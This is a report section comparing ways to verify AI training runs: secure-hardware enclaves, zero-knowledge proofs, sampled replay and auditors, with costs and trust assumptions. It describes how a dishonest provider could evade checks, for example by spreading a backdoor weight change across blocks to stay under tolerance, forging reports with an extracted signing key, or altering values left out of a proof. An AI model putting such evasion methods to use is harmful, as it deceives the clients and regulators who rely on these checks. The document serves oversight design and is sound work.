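| Model | Block size | Extra training time | Storage per 2,048 examples | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 layers, 4 steps | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 layers, 16 steps | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 layers, 4 steps | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 layers, 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |

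The storage adds up quickly. At the lowest rate for Qwen3-14B, fine-tuning on 100,000 examples would produce about 8.7 TB.

Which blocks are best to check depends on how the provider cheats. Skipping half the training steps falsifies half of all blocks, so checking a random 5 percent of all blocks catches the cheating 99 percent of the time. If the provider replaces a tenth of the training examples, only the blocks that read the examples (the input blocks) are false, because later layers correctly process whatever they receive. Checking 20 percent of all blocks then detects the swap 36 percent of the time, while checking 10 percent of the input blocks detects it 98 percent of the time. Tampering with the weights in a single block is as hard to catch as altering a single segment.

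AFTUNE needs a tolerance because the CPU in the enclave rounds differently from the GPUs. Jin and colleagues found that planting a backdoor by changing the weights required changes orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors. That is less reassuring if a provider can spread the change over many blocks and stay within the tolerance in each. The adaptive attack in the *OVIG* experiments passed a check on the distance between weights this way.

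The more basic risk is that somebody extracts a signing key, because a signature proves only that whoever made it had the key. With a key from one genuine chip, a dishonest provider could use an ordinary computer to sign a report of a check that never ran, and the client could not tell the report from a real one. The provider also has the chip, so it can attack the hardware directly. Jin and colleagues leave such attacks out of scope and acknowledge that a compromised enclave would undermine their guarantees.

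A manufacturer that learns of a stolen key can revoke it, but this doesn't show which earlier reports were genuine. Clients can lower the risk by accepting reports only from machines in a guarded building, or by requiring chips from two manufacturers to agree.

Neither precaution is likely to satisfy a government that suspects the manufacturers themselves of sharing keys with a rival. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang make two main objections to hardware-based verification between countries in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Such verification relies on a handful of chip companies, and they expect custom verification chips to take six to ten years.

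### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. For training, the statement might be that the trainer has a dataset with a certain Merkle root and starting weights with a certain hash, and that running the declared training steps on them produces final weights with another hash. The verifier sees only the hashes and the proof, and doesn't have to trust an auditor or a chip manufacturer.

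To make the proof, the trainer expresses the training as a very long list of equations covering every addition and multiplication. It commits to all the values in them, and a random test then checks the equations together. A matrix product shows why such a test can take much less work than repeating the computation. Suppose the trainer claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

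To check that these matrices, $A$, $B$ and $C$, satisfy $AB = C$, the verifier picks a random vector $r$, say $(1, 2)$, and tests whether $A(Br)$ equals $Cr$. Here $Br$ is $(17, 23)$, and both sides equal $(63, 143)$. If the trainer had written 51 instead of 50, $Cr$ would be $(63, 145)$ and the check would fail. For matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, the check takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion for computing the product the ordinary way. Real proof systems apply more elaborate tests of this kind to committed values, so the verifier never sees the matrices.

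However, only the verifier saves work. The trainer has to do the original computation and then perform cryptographic operations on an enormous number of intermediate values, which takes far longer than the training itself.

Rounding is another difficulty, because in floating-point arithmetic $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ would usually differ slightly even if $C$ were right. Existing proof systems for AI models therefore use whole numbers modulo a large prime, which never need rounding, and represent the model's weights in a fixed-point format. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that the proof then covers a slightly different computation from the one the GPUs carried out. They find this acceptable for checking a model's answers, but not for checking that a particular training run took place.

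A proof also covers only what is in its list of equations, as Xia and colleagues note. If the list left out the optimizer's moments, for example, the trainer could change them freely and the proof would still pass.

### What exists and what is projected

In 2024, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues took about 22 minutes to prove one training step of the image classifier VGG-11 on a batch of 16 images. At that speed, proving a single pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take about 48 days.

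By 2026, researchers could produce proofs for much larger models, but only for the small set of added weights in LoRA fine-tuning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds on an A100 GPU to prove one step for the 13-billion-parameter language model OPT-13B. At that rate, proving a 300-step run would take about 21 hours. Xia and colleagues replayed a step of a 7-billion-parameter model in 3.6 seconds, so replay is probably tens of times faster, though the models and machines differ.

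In VeriML, a system from 2021, the trainer commits to every step and then proves only a random selection. Proving ten steps at VeriLoRA's speed would take about 42 minutes, but if only one step was altered, a small sample would rarely include it.

Xia and colleagues describe another 2026 system, zkLLM-PoT, as a study of the final checkpoint's properties, which is different from proving how the trainer arrived at that checkpoint.

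None of these systems can handle the pretraining of a leading model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the work of training by about 500,000. At that rate, proving one day of training would take nearly 1,400 years on the same machines.

Their own proposal, from June 2026, avoids most of this work by proving only small random samples. During training, the developer publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step, while devices on the network cables record hashes of the traffic between machines. When an auditor challenges a step, the developer re-runs it on GPUs and feeds the results into a special program, which proves that they match the published hashes and that a random selection of the calculations is correct. The program would reproduce the GPUs' own 16-bit arithmetic, so the proof would cover the computation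 that took place.

The traffic records matter because the developer produces all the other evidence. Without an independent record, the developer could publish consistent hashes for a training run that never happened.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have measured some of the costs, but the complete system doesn't exist:

| Part of the proposal | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from deterministic training | 1.6 to 8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs |
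| Slowdown from hashing intermediate results | 1.6 to 3.3% | Test of one hashing kernel |
| The same, with better software | 0.5 to 1.5% | Projected |
| Storage for the weights from the last 100 steps | 81 TB | Calculated for a 405-billion-parameter model |
| Total cost to the developer during training | 2 to 10% | Projected for a 405-billion-parameter model |
| Time until a deployable proof of concept | 36 months | Projected |

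The total of 2 to 10 percent doesn't include making the proofs, and it applies only if individual layers aren't split between GPUs. If layers are split, the available settings for deterministic communication reduce bandwidth by 64 to 89 percent, and avoiding this would require new software. The first version wouldn't cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, although many leading developers use both.

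Sampling within a step has the same weakness as sampling segments, because it would almost certainly miss a single false entry among millions. But undeclared training data would normally change a large share of the numbers in a step, so sampling may be enough to detect it if the auditor challenges the right step.

The proposal also depends on exact replay, because the developer must reproduce a challenged step bit for bit before proving anything about it. Work on deterministic training is therefore useful even if proofs replace replay by an auditor.

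Hiding the training data also prevents an auditor from searching it for poisoned documents, whether the developer uses an enclave or a proof. The developer would have to prove further statements about the data, such as that every document passed an agreed filter.

### Choosing among the methods

| Method | What the outsider sees | What the outsider must trust | Cost | Largest scale shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
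| Full publication | Everything | The replay software, and other people's checks unless the outsider repeats them | The developer's secrets, and slow training if replay must work on any hardware | Pretraining of a 1.61-billion-parameter model, with an unknown share certified |
| Auditor on the premises | The auditor's report | The auditor, and the machines used for replay | Staff, computing time and access to secrets | No reported replay of a leading developer's run |
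| Secure hardware | Hashes and a pass or fail for each block | The chip manufacturer, and the secrecy of the signing keys | Fine-tuning takes 11 to 36% longer for the two language models, plus heavy storage | Fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Hashes and a proof | The proof system and its list of equations | About 250 seconds per step at the largest scale | One LoRA step on a 13-billion-parameter model |

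A client who hires a contractor can already use secure hardware to check the work, because the client supplies the data and the contractor has limited means and motive to break into a chip. For a regulator checking a domestic developer, the most practical choice seems to be an auditor with the right to replay parts of the training run. This requires no new cryptography, and the two largest obstacles are getting the developer to train deterministically and obtaining enough machines.

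Rival governments have the hardest problem, since they may distrust each other's auditors and chip manufacturers and are unlikely to publish their models. Zero-knowledge proofs would suit them best but are also the furthest from working at the necessary scale.
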